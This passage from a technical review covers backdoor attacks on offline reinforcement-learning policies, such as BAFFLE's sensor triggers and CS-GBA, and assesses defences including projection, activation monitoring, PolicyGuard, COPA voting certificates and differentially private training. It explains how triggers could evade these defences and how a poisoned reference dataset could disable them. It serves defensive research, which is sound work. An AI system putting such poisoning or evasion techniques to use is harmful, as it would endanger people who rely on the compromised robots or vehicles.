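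|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the hip and subtract 1 from the knee | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) |
| Set the knee to 2, a high but normal value | (−1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Set both to 0, the median of each | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The projection undoes the first change completely. It removes the mismatch between the joints in the second, but the policy's input now shows both joints moving forward when both are moving back. The projection does not affect the third change.

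#### The sample bound

Bharti and colleagues prove a guarantee for triggers like the first, under several assumptions. The attacker can add a trigger only in the discarded directions, and triggered observations have an average size of at most B. The backdoored policy acts optimally on clean observations, and its action probabilities change by at most L times the change in the observation. Clean observations stay within fixed limits in the discarded directions, and extreme values are rare in all directions, with a constant K measuring how rare. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

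Let V* be the best possible discounted return and V the return of the protected policy under attack. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

V* − V ≤ L / (1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

provided that the number of clean samples is at least

n ≥ C · d · B² · L² · K⁴ · ‖Σ‖² · (D + log(2/δ)) / (g² · (1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

The λ's are the variances in the discarded directions, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, g is the gap between the smallest variance kept and the largest one discarded, and C is a fixed constant. The term ε is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The first term is the error from discarding real information, and more samples do not reduce it.

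The powers of 1 − γ appear because one wrong step can affect everything that follows. In Bharti and colleagues' two-dimensional example, a single triggered step earns the agent a reward of 1 but leaves it where it earns nothing more. The correct step would have earned 0 at first but γ / (1 − γ) in total, which is 99 if γ is 0.99.

This makes the guarantee weak for long tasks. With γ at 0.99, no policy can have a discounted return above 100, while the first term is 10,000 · L times the square root of the discarded variance. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless L times that square root is below 0.01, which requires almost no normal variation in the discarded directions.

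#### Results on two Atari games

Bharti and colleagues first tested the method on a version of Boxing in which the observation is 32 numbers from the game's memory. Their trigger wrote 255 into a byte that is always 0 in normal play. This is the ideal case for the method because clean observations don't vary along the direction the trigger changes. With the trigger present, 24 clean samples were enough to restore the policy's normal score.

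In Breakout, the observation was four stacked images with 28,224 pixels in total, and the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square in the top-left part of the screen. The projection again restored the normal score, but the defender needed tens of thousands of samples and kept about 20,000 directions. If d, the number of directions kept, is too small, the policy can't see parts of the game, and if it is too large, the trigger still reaches the policy. Bharti and colleagues set d just before the variances drop sharply.

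The BIRD experiments tested the same defence on four Atari games, with less favourable results. Projection raised the triggered scores from 8 to 140 on Breakout and from 150 to 6,180 on Qbert. But without the trigger, the protected policies scored 46 to 63 per cent less than the unprotected ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the projection distorts clean observations too. A developer would notice such a loss at once and might prefer to train a new policy.

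### Triggers that survive the projection

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested whether an attacker could avoid the directions that the projection discards. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to remove tiles from a wall. The trigger is one missing tile in a place where the rules make a gap practically impossible. Tiles often disappear in normal play, so the pixels vary and the projection keeps those directions.

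The projection again removed a white square in the corner, but it did not remove the missing-tile trigger, and the backdoored agent kept failing. Changing the number of samples or directions made little difference. The computation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

BAFFLE's robot triggers consist of ordinary sensor values, so a projection may not remove them either. The effect would depend on how closely the three overwritten velocities follow the robot's other 14 readings. If they vary independently, as in a healthy robot's loosely coupled joints, the projection has no low-variance direction to discard and leaves the trigger intact. CS-GBA's trigger breaks a correlation between readings, so it resembles the second row of the table above. A projection would weaken it but leave a false reading behind, which may be enough to make a walker fall. The white patch on Carla-Lane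 looks like the best candidate for this defence if the corner it covers changes little from frame to frame.

### Watching the policy's neurons

Vyas and colleagues propose monitoring the policy network's neuron activations instead. A trigger may look ordinary on the screen, but it has to change these activations to change the policy's action. Activation clustering relies on the same idea, but Vyas and colleagues' detector needs no triggered inputs. It learns each neuron's normal range from clean operation and then checks for values outside that range.

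One experiment used a small grid world in which an agent had to get past a river of lava to reach a goal. The lava's position changed in every episode. When an extra strip of lava formed a plus sign with the river, the backdoored agent walked into the lava. Without the plus sign, the backdoored and clean agents did equally well, reaching the goal in about 95 per cent of 1,000 test episodes.

The defender needs to read the network's activations and run the agent without the trigger. The procedure has three steps:

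1. Run 10,000 clean episodes and record the activations of 64 neurons.
2. Set a lower limit for each neuron at the 0.5th, 1st or 2nd percentile of its activations, and an upper limit at the 98th, 99th or 99.5th.
3. In a new episode, count the activations outside these limits, and raise an alarm if the count passes a threshold.

The threshold is needed because clean activations sometimes fall outside the range too. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, about 2.6 of the 64 neurons would be outside their range on an average clean observation.

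With those limits, the best detector caught 92 per cent of the triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of the clean ones, for an F1 of 0.94. This result is encouraging for such a simple method, but it comes from one agent, one trigger and one game. Vyas and colleagues also compared nine pairs of limits and 80 thresholds. A defender who has never seen the trigger could not use triggered episodes to choose among them, and would probably do somewhat worse.

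An alarm is useful only if something else can take control. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a post on the Bentham's Gaze blog about the same experiments, suggests handing control of a self-driving car to its human driver. That could work if the alarm comes before the harmful action, but the published rates are per episode and don't show how early the detector reacts. A walking robot would need a backup controller that can take over within a few steps.

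This detector's performance against BAFFLE is hard to predict. The phases of the stride may have hidden the trigger from activation clustering, but they would not affect limits on single neurons in the same way. Such limits could still miss a trigger that produces an unusual combination of activations if each activation stays within its normal range.

### Scoring each step by its uncertainty

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) assume that the defender cannot inspect the policy's internals. The defender records what the policy observes and does in a clean environment, then scores each step during operation by how far it departs from that record.

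The score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance that measures its uncertainty. The variance is small near the training data and grows with distance. In the simplest version, with one noise-free data point and suitable units, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Guo and Huang use only the variance, as a measure of how unusual an input is.

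1. Collect 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each.
2. Train a recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step and keeps a running summary, together with a Gaussian process that predicts the episode's final reward from the summaries.
3. During operation, take the episode so far, including the current observation and action, and attach endings from recorded clean episodes. This produces a set of complete "pseudo trajectories".
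4. Compute the variance at the current step in each of them, discard the highest and lowest quarters, and average the rest.
5. Treat the step as triggered if the average is above a threshold.

The method needs the endings because the model was built for whole episodes and the rest of the current episode is still unknown. In tests, it needed at least 64 endings to work at its best. Because the score includes the action the policy has just chosen, the defender can block that action before the agent carries it out.

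#### What an AUROC of 0.856 means

Guo and Huang report the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three triggered steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three clean steps score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered step scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The measure does not depend on any particular threshold.

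PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on three Atari games with a small patch as the trigger, and 0.859 on four two-player games with BackdooRL's trigger moves. Its lowest score on a single game was 0.766, in a race between ant-like robots. STRIP, a defence adapted from image classifiers, scored higher on the Atari games, at 0.900, but it needs the probability of every action. SHINE, an earlier defence for reinforcement learning, scored 0.819 and 0.796 and can identify triggered steps only after the episode has ended.

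Guo and Huang also tried a cruder attack, in which the attacker supplies two policies and a line of code that switches to the bad one when the trigger appears. STRIP fell to 0.482, about the level of guessing, and Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse did no better. PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878. It can detect a backdoor regardless of how the backdoor works inside, as long as the resulting behaviour is unusual.

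#### False alarms

A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when triggers are rare. Guo and Huang give alarm rates for one further attack, Q-Inception. On Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3 per cent of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1 per cent of clean ones. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a 20-step trigger, those rates would give about 15 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Flagging one clean step in ten is a lot for a controller that acts many times a second, although the conference's lay summary of *PolicyGuard* describes the method as "rarely raising false alarms". Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms if they are scattered, but would let the first triggered actions through.

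PolicyGuard has an advantage over projection against BAFFLE because its score covers the action as well as the three velocities. It can therefore pick up an unusual kick in the middle of a stride even if the velocities are ordinary. It has the same advantage against a clean-label backdoor that makes a car accelerate into a bend. CS-GBA's harmful actions would be harder to spot because they stay close to the recorded ones.

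Guo and Huang tested something similar in two of the two-player games, where their attacker kept the harmful actions so close to normal ones that the uncertainty score did not rise. At the usual poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the agent did not learn the backdoor. Above 40 per cent it did, but it then won fewer ordinary games, and its triggered steps became easy to detect again. They conclude that a backdoor cannot be effective, stay hidden and preserve the agent's ordinary performance all at once. Walking robots may be an exception, since CS-GBA made the return on Walker2D collapse with only small changes to the recorded actions.

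### Clean interaction without a simulator

The tests of PolicyCleanse, BIRD and PolicyGuard include BackdooRL, the attack closest to offline poisoning in any of these experiments. Its victims learn by imitation, as in behaviour cloning, but the attacker also runs the training. Backdoors planted through a dataset alone may be weaker, which could make them either easier to remove or harder to notice.

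All five defences require trigger-free interaction with the environment. The D4RL tasks come with simulators, so anyone could run the defences on BAFFLE's walkers and runners. This is harder for people who use offline learning because they have no simulator. PolicyCleanse and BIRD make the policy fail repeatedly until they find the cause, which nobody could do with patients. Projection and activation limits need only normal operation. Bharti and colleagues suggest driving a suspect car around a closed facility for a few days. PolicyGuard also needs only normal operation, but its 20,000 episodes could contain up to 4 million steps, four times as many as the Walker2D dataset.

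A developer without a simulator might use the downloaded dataset as the record of normal behaviour. If the dataset is poisoned, this could disable the defence. In Boxing, for example, if the attacker takes the byte that is always 0 in clean play and sets it to 255 in a tenth of the records, its variance rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.9 × 255², or about 5,850, and the projection would treat that direction as safe. A neuron active only when the trigger is present would be active on a tenth of the records, so the 98th percentile would lie among its triggered values and the limit would no longer catch them. PolicyGuard's model would learn that the trigger and the harmful action normally go together. A smaller sample from a trusted source would work better than the full dataset, even if it were too small to train a good policy.

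The newest defences also work on the policy while it runs. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the safe subspace to programs that control mobile-phone networks. It checks whether an observation looks triggered before cleaning it, and it also estimates the subspace from clean operation. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) proposes another online defence. *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo planning, which tries out possible futures before choosing an action. This planning needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and an offline user would have to learn that model from the same suspect records.

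## Defences that act on the dataset or the training

A developer who downloads a dataset has more ways to defend against a backdoor than one who downloads a finished policy. They can train in a way that limits the effect of a few bad records, try to undo that effect after training, or inspect the records before training. The strongest claims are for certified defences, because each has a proof of how much poisoned data the training can withstand.

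### Splitting the data and voting

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, built a certified defence on a simple fact. A poisoned trajectory can influence only a policy that trains on it, so the developer trains many policies on separate parts of the data:

1. Compute a hash of each trajectory, which is a number that depends only on the trajectory's contents, and use it to assign the trajectory to one of u groups.
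2. Train a separate "subpolicy" on each group.
3. In each state, let every subpolicy vote for an action, and take the action with the most votes. Ties go to whichever action comes first in a fixed order.

Each trajectory's group must not depend on the other trajectories in the dataset. Otherwise, adding one trajectory could move others into different groups and affect many subpolicies at once.

Let n_a be the number of votes for the winning action and n_b the number for a rival. The winning action is certain to stay the same if the attacker makes at most K changes to the dataset, where

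K = ⌊(n_a − n_b − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest K applies. The formula divides by two because a subpolicy that switches from the winner to the rival narrows the lead by two votes. Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change, but replacing one counts as two because the old and new versions may fall in different groups.

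Suppose 50 subpolicies vote on what a car should do, with 31 for braking, 14 for accelerating and 5 for steering left. Braking comes first in the order, so K is ⌊17 / 2⌋, or 8:

| Subpolicies that switch from brake to gas | Brake | Gas | Left | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 14 | 5 | Brake |
| 8 | 23 | 22 | 5 | Brake |
| 9 | 22 | 23 | 5 | Gas |

The car therefore still brakes if the attacker adds eight trajectories or replaces four. With 50 groups, K cannot exceed 25, even when every subpolicy agrees. More groups would raise this limit but leave each subpolicy with less data.

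*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) tested COPA on two Atari games with DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm. The average K was 10.1 on Freeway, where the dataset had 976 trajectories, and 6.6 on Breakout, where it had 3,648. COPA scored 18 per cent lower than ordinary training on Freeway and 15 per cent lower on Breakout.

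COPA also requires a short list of possible actions. With continuous actions like Walker2D's, two subpolicies would almost never cast the same vote.

### Votes in a triggered state

Wu and colleagues aimed to certify a policy in a clean environment, and they computed K along ordinary episodes. But the proof depends only on the votes in a given state, so it also holds when that state contains a trigger. If the amount of poison is within K in that state, the policy takes the same action it would have taken after training on clean data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, since the votes are available at every step while the policy runs. The published averages do not show how large K would be in triggered states, where even clean subpolicies might disagree more than usual.

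A large K can also mislead. Suppose the poison has reached every group, and all 50 subpolicies vote for a harmful action when the trigger is present. The formula then gives a K of 24 or 25 for the harmful action. The calculation is correct, because no set of 24 changes to the poisoned dataset would alter the vote, but the clean dataset differs from it by many more changes. The certificate is reassuring only if the developer has another reason to believe that the attacker changed few trajectories.

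One version of COPA adds up the votes from several recent states. In Wu and colleagues' example, six subpolicies split three to three in the current state, so K is 0. Also counting the six previous states gives 36 votes to 6 and raises K to 2. This could also weaken the effect of a brief trigger, though that is an inference. If all 50 subpolicies have the backdoor and the trigger appears for one step, the harmful action gets 50 votes and the normal action can get 300 from the other six states. The harmful action would win only after the trigger had been present for four steps, so a 20-step trigger would still work.

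Another version picks the number of recent states that gives the largest average lead. This version would lose this protection, because the triggered state alone has a unanimous lead of 50 votes. Summing votes over recent states works only when the right action changes slowly. It raised K on Freeway, but voting on the current state alone was often better on Breakout and on Highway, a simulated driving task.

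### Limiting each record's influence with noise

Liu and colleagues use differential privacy, a technique developed to stop published statistics and trained models from revealing personal records. Training is differentially private if a small change to the dataset barely changes the probability of any outcome. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by at most r changes, and any set S of possible policies, this means

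P(training on D gives a policy in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a policy in S) + δ

The numbers ε and δ are small when the dataset change has little effect, and they grow with r. To satisfy the inequality, the training limits the size of each record's contribution to an update and then adds random noise. The developer chooses whether a "record" is a transition or a whole trajectory, and the certificate is expressed in that unit. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies this way, each with its own random noise.

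Their first guarantee concerns the return. If returns lie between 0 and b, and J is the expected return after training on clean data, then after r changes the expected return is at least

e^(−ε) · (J − bδ)

If J is 80, b is 100, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.607 × 79, or about 48. This version also works for continuous actions and for environments that involve chance.

The other guarantee concerns a single action. Let p_a be the probability that a policy from this random training prefers action a in the given state. Action a remains the most likely choice if, for every rival b,

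e^(−ε) · (p_a − δ) > e^ε · p_b + δ

Fifty policies give only an estimate of these probabilities. In a game with three actions, even a unanimous vote shows only that p_a is at least 0.85 and p_b is at most 0.15, at the 99.9 per cent confidence level that Liu and colleagues use. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.5, the two sides are 0.52 and 0.25, so the action is safe. If ε is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.41, and the guarantee no longer holds.

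The table gives the results for DQN. Both datasets have 2 million transitions. The last two columns are averages over the steps of an episode and are based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks the noise more closely and gave much larger certificates.

| Training | Average score | Transitions tolerated | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | – | – |
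| Freeway, noise level 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout, noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

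At similar scores, the noise defence tolerates about six times as many changed trajectories as COPA on Freeway but hardly more on Breakout. The counts are not quite comparable, since Liu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as one change. Even the highest transition figure at any single step, 200 on Freeway, is only 0.01 per cent of the dataset.

Liu and colleagues certified the return of policies trained with IQL on Half-Cheetah. The average score was 96.47 without noise and 87.0 at noise level 2. At that level, the certified minimum was 48.76 if the attacker changed 200 of the 2,000 trajectories and 23.17 if they changed 400. Liu and colleagues also ran two attacks, one that randomised the rewards in those trajectories and one that reversed them. The lowest average score under these attacks was 60.97, well above the certified minimum, but neither attack used a trigger.

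In its headline comparison, the paper reports that its method tolerates poison in up to 7 per cent of the training data before the guaranteed return falls by half, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. This comparison needs some care because COPA's figure must come from a far larger dataset. The 7 per cent is about 70 of Freeway's 976 trajectories, but 0.008 per cent of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. COPA's return bound was also restricted to 400 of Freeway's usual 2,000 steps, because it searches every sequence of actions the attacker could cause.

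The return bounds may also be somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues estimate J from 500 test episodes, ten for each of the 50 policies, and use a formula that assumes the episodes are independent. But the ten episodes for each policy all depend on how its training happened to turn out. The formula subtracts about 9 per cent of the maximum return for 500 independent episodes, but would subtract about 28 per cent for 50.

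#### The return while the trigger is present

The proof applies to anything computed from the policy, so it also covers the return in an environment where the trigger appears. J is then the return of an unpoisoned policy under the same trigger. For brief triggers this may be close to the ordinary return, since in Gong and colleagues' control test the trigger reduced the returns of unpoisoned robot policies by only 4.0 per cent. But the published minimum of 48.76 comes from episodes without a trigger.

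A developer with poisoned data gets a weaker guarantee, because they can measure only the poisoned policy's clean return. They would have to apply the bound twice, first to estimate a clean policy's return and then to get from that estimate to the triggered return. On Half-Cheetah with 10 per cent of trajectories poisoned, the bound guarantees 56 per cent of the return. Applying it twice guarantees roughly 31 per cent, even if the trigger doesn't affect clean policies.

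### Why BAFFLE exceeds the certificates

BAFFLE alters 10 per cent of transitions, chosen at random. The probability that a 1,000-step trajectory stays clean is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. D4RL's Half-Cheetah dataset has 1,000 trajectories of that length, so the attack will alter steps in all of them. COPA would count this as 2,000 changes, two per trajectory, and its limit with 50 groups is 25.

Voting would not help in practice either. Each group would have about 20 trajectories with 20,000 transitions, and about 2,000 of those would contain the trigger, so every subpolicy would still train on the same mixture of clean and poisoned data.

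A certificate that counts transitions does not cover the attack either. Ten per cent of 2 million transitions is 200,000, a thousand times the highest certified number on Freeway. BAFFLE might still fail against noisy training, because guarantees describe the worst case and the noise might weaken the backdoor even where no guarantee applies. Only an experiment could show how much.

If the attacker replaces only 3 of the 1,000 trajectories, COPA counts six changes, so at most six subpolicies can change their votes. In the braking example, where K is 8, the car would still brake with the trigger in view.

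CS-GBA picks its transitions by TD error, so they may cluster in certain trajectories. Even so, 5 per cent of a million transitions would fill at least 50 trajectories of 1,000 steps. That counts as 100 changes, which is still too many for COPA. An attacker who altered 10 per cent of the trajectories would stay within the range that Liu and colleagues tested on Half-Cheetah. Their bound would then guarantee about half the return, not much more than undefended policies kept under BAFFLE's 20-step trigger.

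Certificates based on the number of poisoned trajectories suit datasets pooled from many contributors, where each person can alter only their own uploads. An attacker who controls the whole file can spread the poison across as many trajectories as they like. The pooled dataset must also be large. Splitting Bühler and Schutera's 323 robot demonstrations among 50 subpolicies would give each about six, probably too few to learn the task. The 22,900 demonstrations from LeRobot users would give each about 458.

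### Algorithms that tolerate corrupted data

Other algorithms aim to learn well from corrupted data without certifying a particular policy. Wu and colleagues describe a robust version of least-squares value iteration, a method that fits Q-values by regression. Its guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, an assumption too simple for most real tasks. Liu and colleagues add that such guarantees usually bound how far the learned policy is from the best possible one. Nobody can compute the best policy for a realistic task, so the guarantees give no usable number.

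A common way to make training more robust is to limit the influence of records whose targets are far from the model's estimates. With a squared error, a record whose target is 10 away from the estimate has ten times as much influence as one whose target is 1 away. With a loss that grows only linearly for errors above 1, the two have equal influence, so a few wildly wrong rewards distort training less.

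Judging from how the loss works, this should help less against a backdoor. BAFFLE's false rewards are of ordinary size, so its poisoned records never have to fit very badly. Once the network has learned the trigger, it predicts those records well, and the loss does not discount them.

### Making an agent forget trajectories

Suppose a developer learns after training that certain trajectories contain poison. They can delete those trajectories and train again, but this may be slow. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJDELETER*, offer a faster method that alters the trained agent in two phases:

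1. *Forgetting* lowers the agent's Q-values on the trajectories to forget and raises them on the remaining ones.
2. *Convergence training* brings the agent's value estimates on the remaining trajectories back towards those of the original agent, because pushing in two directions at once can make training unstable.

TrajDeleter was tested with six offline algorithms on three simulated robot tasks. It took about 1.5 per cent of the time needed to train from scratch and removed an average of 94.8 per cent of the chosen trajectories. The resulting agents' returns differed from those of retrained agents by 2.2, 0.9 and 1.6 per cent on the three tasks.

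A companion method, TrajAuditor, estimates whether an agent has forgotten a trajectory. It makes several fine-tuned copies of the original agent and compares their value estimates on the trajectory with those of the altered agent. If the estimates differ enough, it counts the trajectory as forgotten. Its F1 score was 0.87 or 0.88 on each task, so the 94.8 per cent includes some errors.

TrajDeleter requires the trained agent, the dataset and a list of the trajectories to forget, but it doesn't help the developer find the poisoned ones. Even a perfect list would be useless against BAFFLE on Half-Cheetah, because it would include every trajectory and leave nothing to train on. TrajDeleter is well suited to a dataset with three poisoned trajectories in 1,000. COPA is too, because a developer using it could delete the three and retrain at most three of the 50 subpolicies.

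The definition of forgetting is also a problem for backdoors. Gong, Li and colleagues want the agent to perform *worse* in states from forgotten trajectories, as if they were unfamiliar. This makes sense for private data, but the owner of a backdoored walker wants it to walk normally when the trigger appears. Lowering the value of a kick could make the agent stop kicking, or it could make the agent choose another bad action. A developer would need to test the repaired agent on triggered states, which can be taken from the poisoned trajectories.

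### Hashes and dataset audits

A publisher can also protect a dataset with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file. The publisher posts the code, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute it and check that the two match. Changing even one reward changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

Comparing a dataset file's checksum with the published one detects changes made by a stranger who alters the file and uploads it elsewhere. It also detects changes made by a later maintainer, as long as the user has the original checksum from a separate source. If the checksum is on the same page as the file, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. The comparison can't detect poison added by a malicious publisher, who computes the checksum after adding it.

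Policies often come without a clear account of their training data. *ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a policy was trained on a given dataset, so that data owners can detect unlicensed use. The auditor trains a network to predict the return that follows each recorded state and action. The auditor also trains several "shadow" policies on the dataset, then uses the network to score the actions that these policies and the suspect policy choose in the recorded states. If the suspect policy's scores fall within the range of the shadow policies' scores, it was probably trained on the same data.

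The audit was over 95 per cent accurate across four algorithms and three tasks, with false positive rates below 2.88 per cent. Nine shadow policies were enough for over 90 per cent accuracy. The auditor needs the dataset and the ability to query the policy, but no simulator and no access to the policy's internals.

Testing whether a policy was trained on a particular dataset would be most useful against backdoors after someone has exposed a poisoned dataset. Owners of downloaded policies could then check whether theirs were trained on it. But BAFFLE's poisoned version shares 90 per cent of its transitions with the clean one, so a policy trained on the clean version might also test positive. Once the poisoned records are known, it is simpler to run the policy on each triggered state and its clean original, and see whether the action changes.

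### Looking for contradictions in the records

Records poisoned by BAFFLE or CS-GBA should contain contradictions, because the attacker writes new numbers into a recording of a physical process. Hashes and audits do not look for these contradictions. The checks below are inferred from the attacks' published descriptions, not from experiments on poisoned data.

The simplest check is to search for the repeated values that BAFFLE's fixed trigger and reward leave in the dataset. Clean data will contain some repeats too, for instance where the Walker2D simulator cuts off velocities at −10 and 10, or where a policy pushes a motor to its limit. Those repeats are at the limits of a range, whereas BAFFLE's repeated velocities are medians. If the attacker varied the values slightly, the developer would have to look for an unusually dense cluster of records with similar values. To make the cluster less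 dense, the attacker would have to spread the trigger over a wider range, which would make the trigger harder for the policy to learn.

#### Rewards that don't fit the movement

When the reward formula is public, the developer can check the recorded rewards by recomputing them. Walker2D's reward is roughly the forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for using the motors. A robot moving at 2.6 metres per second should receive about 3.6, so a recorded reward of 4.5 would be suspicious. The calculation is exact if the file stores the robot's position along the track. Otherwise it is approximate, because the speed changes during a step.

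BAFFLE may be especially easy to detect this way. *TrojanTO* tested BAFFLE's median velocities on features 8 to 10, which in the simulator's usual order are the torso's forward, vertical and rotational speeds. If BAFFLE used the same features, every altered record would pair the median forward speed with a 75th-percentile reward.

Recomputing the rewards would remove the false ones without having to detect them, but it would not remove the backdoor. In the two-step example, a triggered kick in state A would get back its original reward of 3 and still lead to state B, so its value would be 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, the same as for pushing off. The kick would also still be the only action recorded with the trigger, so behaviour cloning would copy it whatever its reward.

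#### Next states that don't fit the action

Within a trajectory, the next state in one record should exactly match the state in the following record. If the attacker writes a trigger into a state and leaves the preceding record unchanged, the two copies differ. Comparing them requires no simulator, but it is impossible when the file stores each state only once.

The developer can still compare positions with velocities. If a knee angle changes from 0.10 to 0.14 radians in a 0.01-second step, the knee moved at an average of 4 radians per second. Recorded velocities of 0.3 at the start of the step and 4.1 at the end would imply an average of about 2.2, so one of the readings is probably false.

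The developer can check a recorded action by putting the simulator into the recorded state, applying the action and comparing the result with the recorded next state. If BAFFLE keeps the original next state, its records pair a harmful action with the outcome of a sensible one, and the simulated result should differ from the recorded one. CS-GBA changes the action less, so the difference would be smaller. Simulator versions also give slightly different results, and the developer would have to use trusted records to find out how much difference is normal.

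A network trained to predict the next state could replace a simulator when none is available. Qiu and colleagues recommend such a model, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, as a defence against poisoning. If the model is trained on poisoned data, it may learn to predict odd outcomes when the trigger is present. But it could not predict them precisely, because the altered records no longer contain the action that caused them.

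The table applies the three checks to attacks from the earlier sections:

| Attack | Repeated values | Wrong rewards | Impossible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE | Three velocities and the reward | Yes | Yes |
| CS-GBA | One sensor reading and the reward | Yes | Yes, though the action changes little |
| Clean-label patch in Car Racing | The same pixels in many frames | No | A patch that flickers between frames, if the frames are in order |
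| "!Imperio" on the desktop arm | One camera image and one joint position | No rewards to check | An image that stays still while the arm should move |
| GoBA on a robot arm | Nothing unusual | No rewards to check | No |

GoBA leaves no such traces because people recorded the arm actually moving the labelled box. The movement contradicts only the written instruction, and someone would have to watch the demonstration to notice. An attacker with a simulator could do something similar for a walking robot by starting it in a triggered state, making it kick, and recording the real outcome. This could work well against behaviour cloning, but it would weaken an attack on an algorithm that uses rewards, because the accurate record would show that the kick leads to a fall.

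Unlike TrajDeleter, these checks can flag single transitions, so a developer could delete BAFFLE's poison without losing whole trajectories. If the checks missed only a few poisoned records, a certificate might cover those that remained, but the developer could not directly count them.
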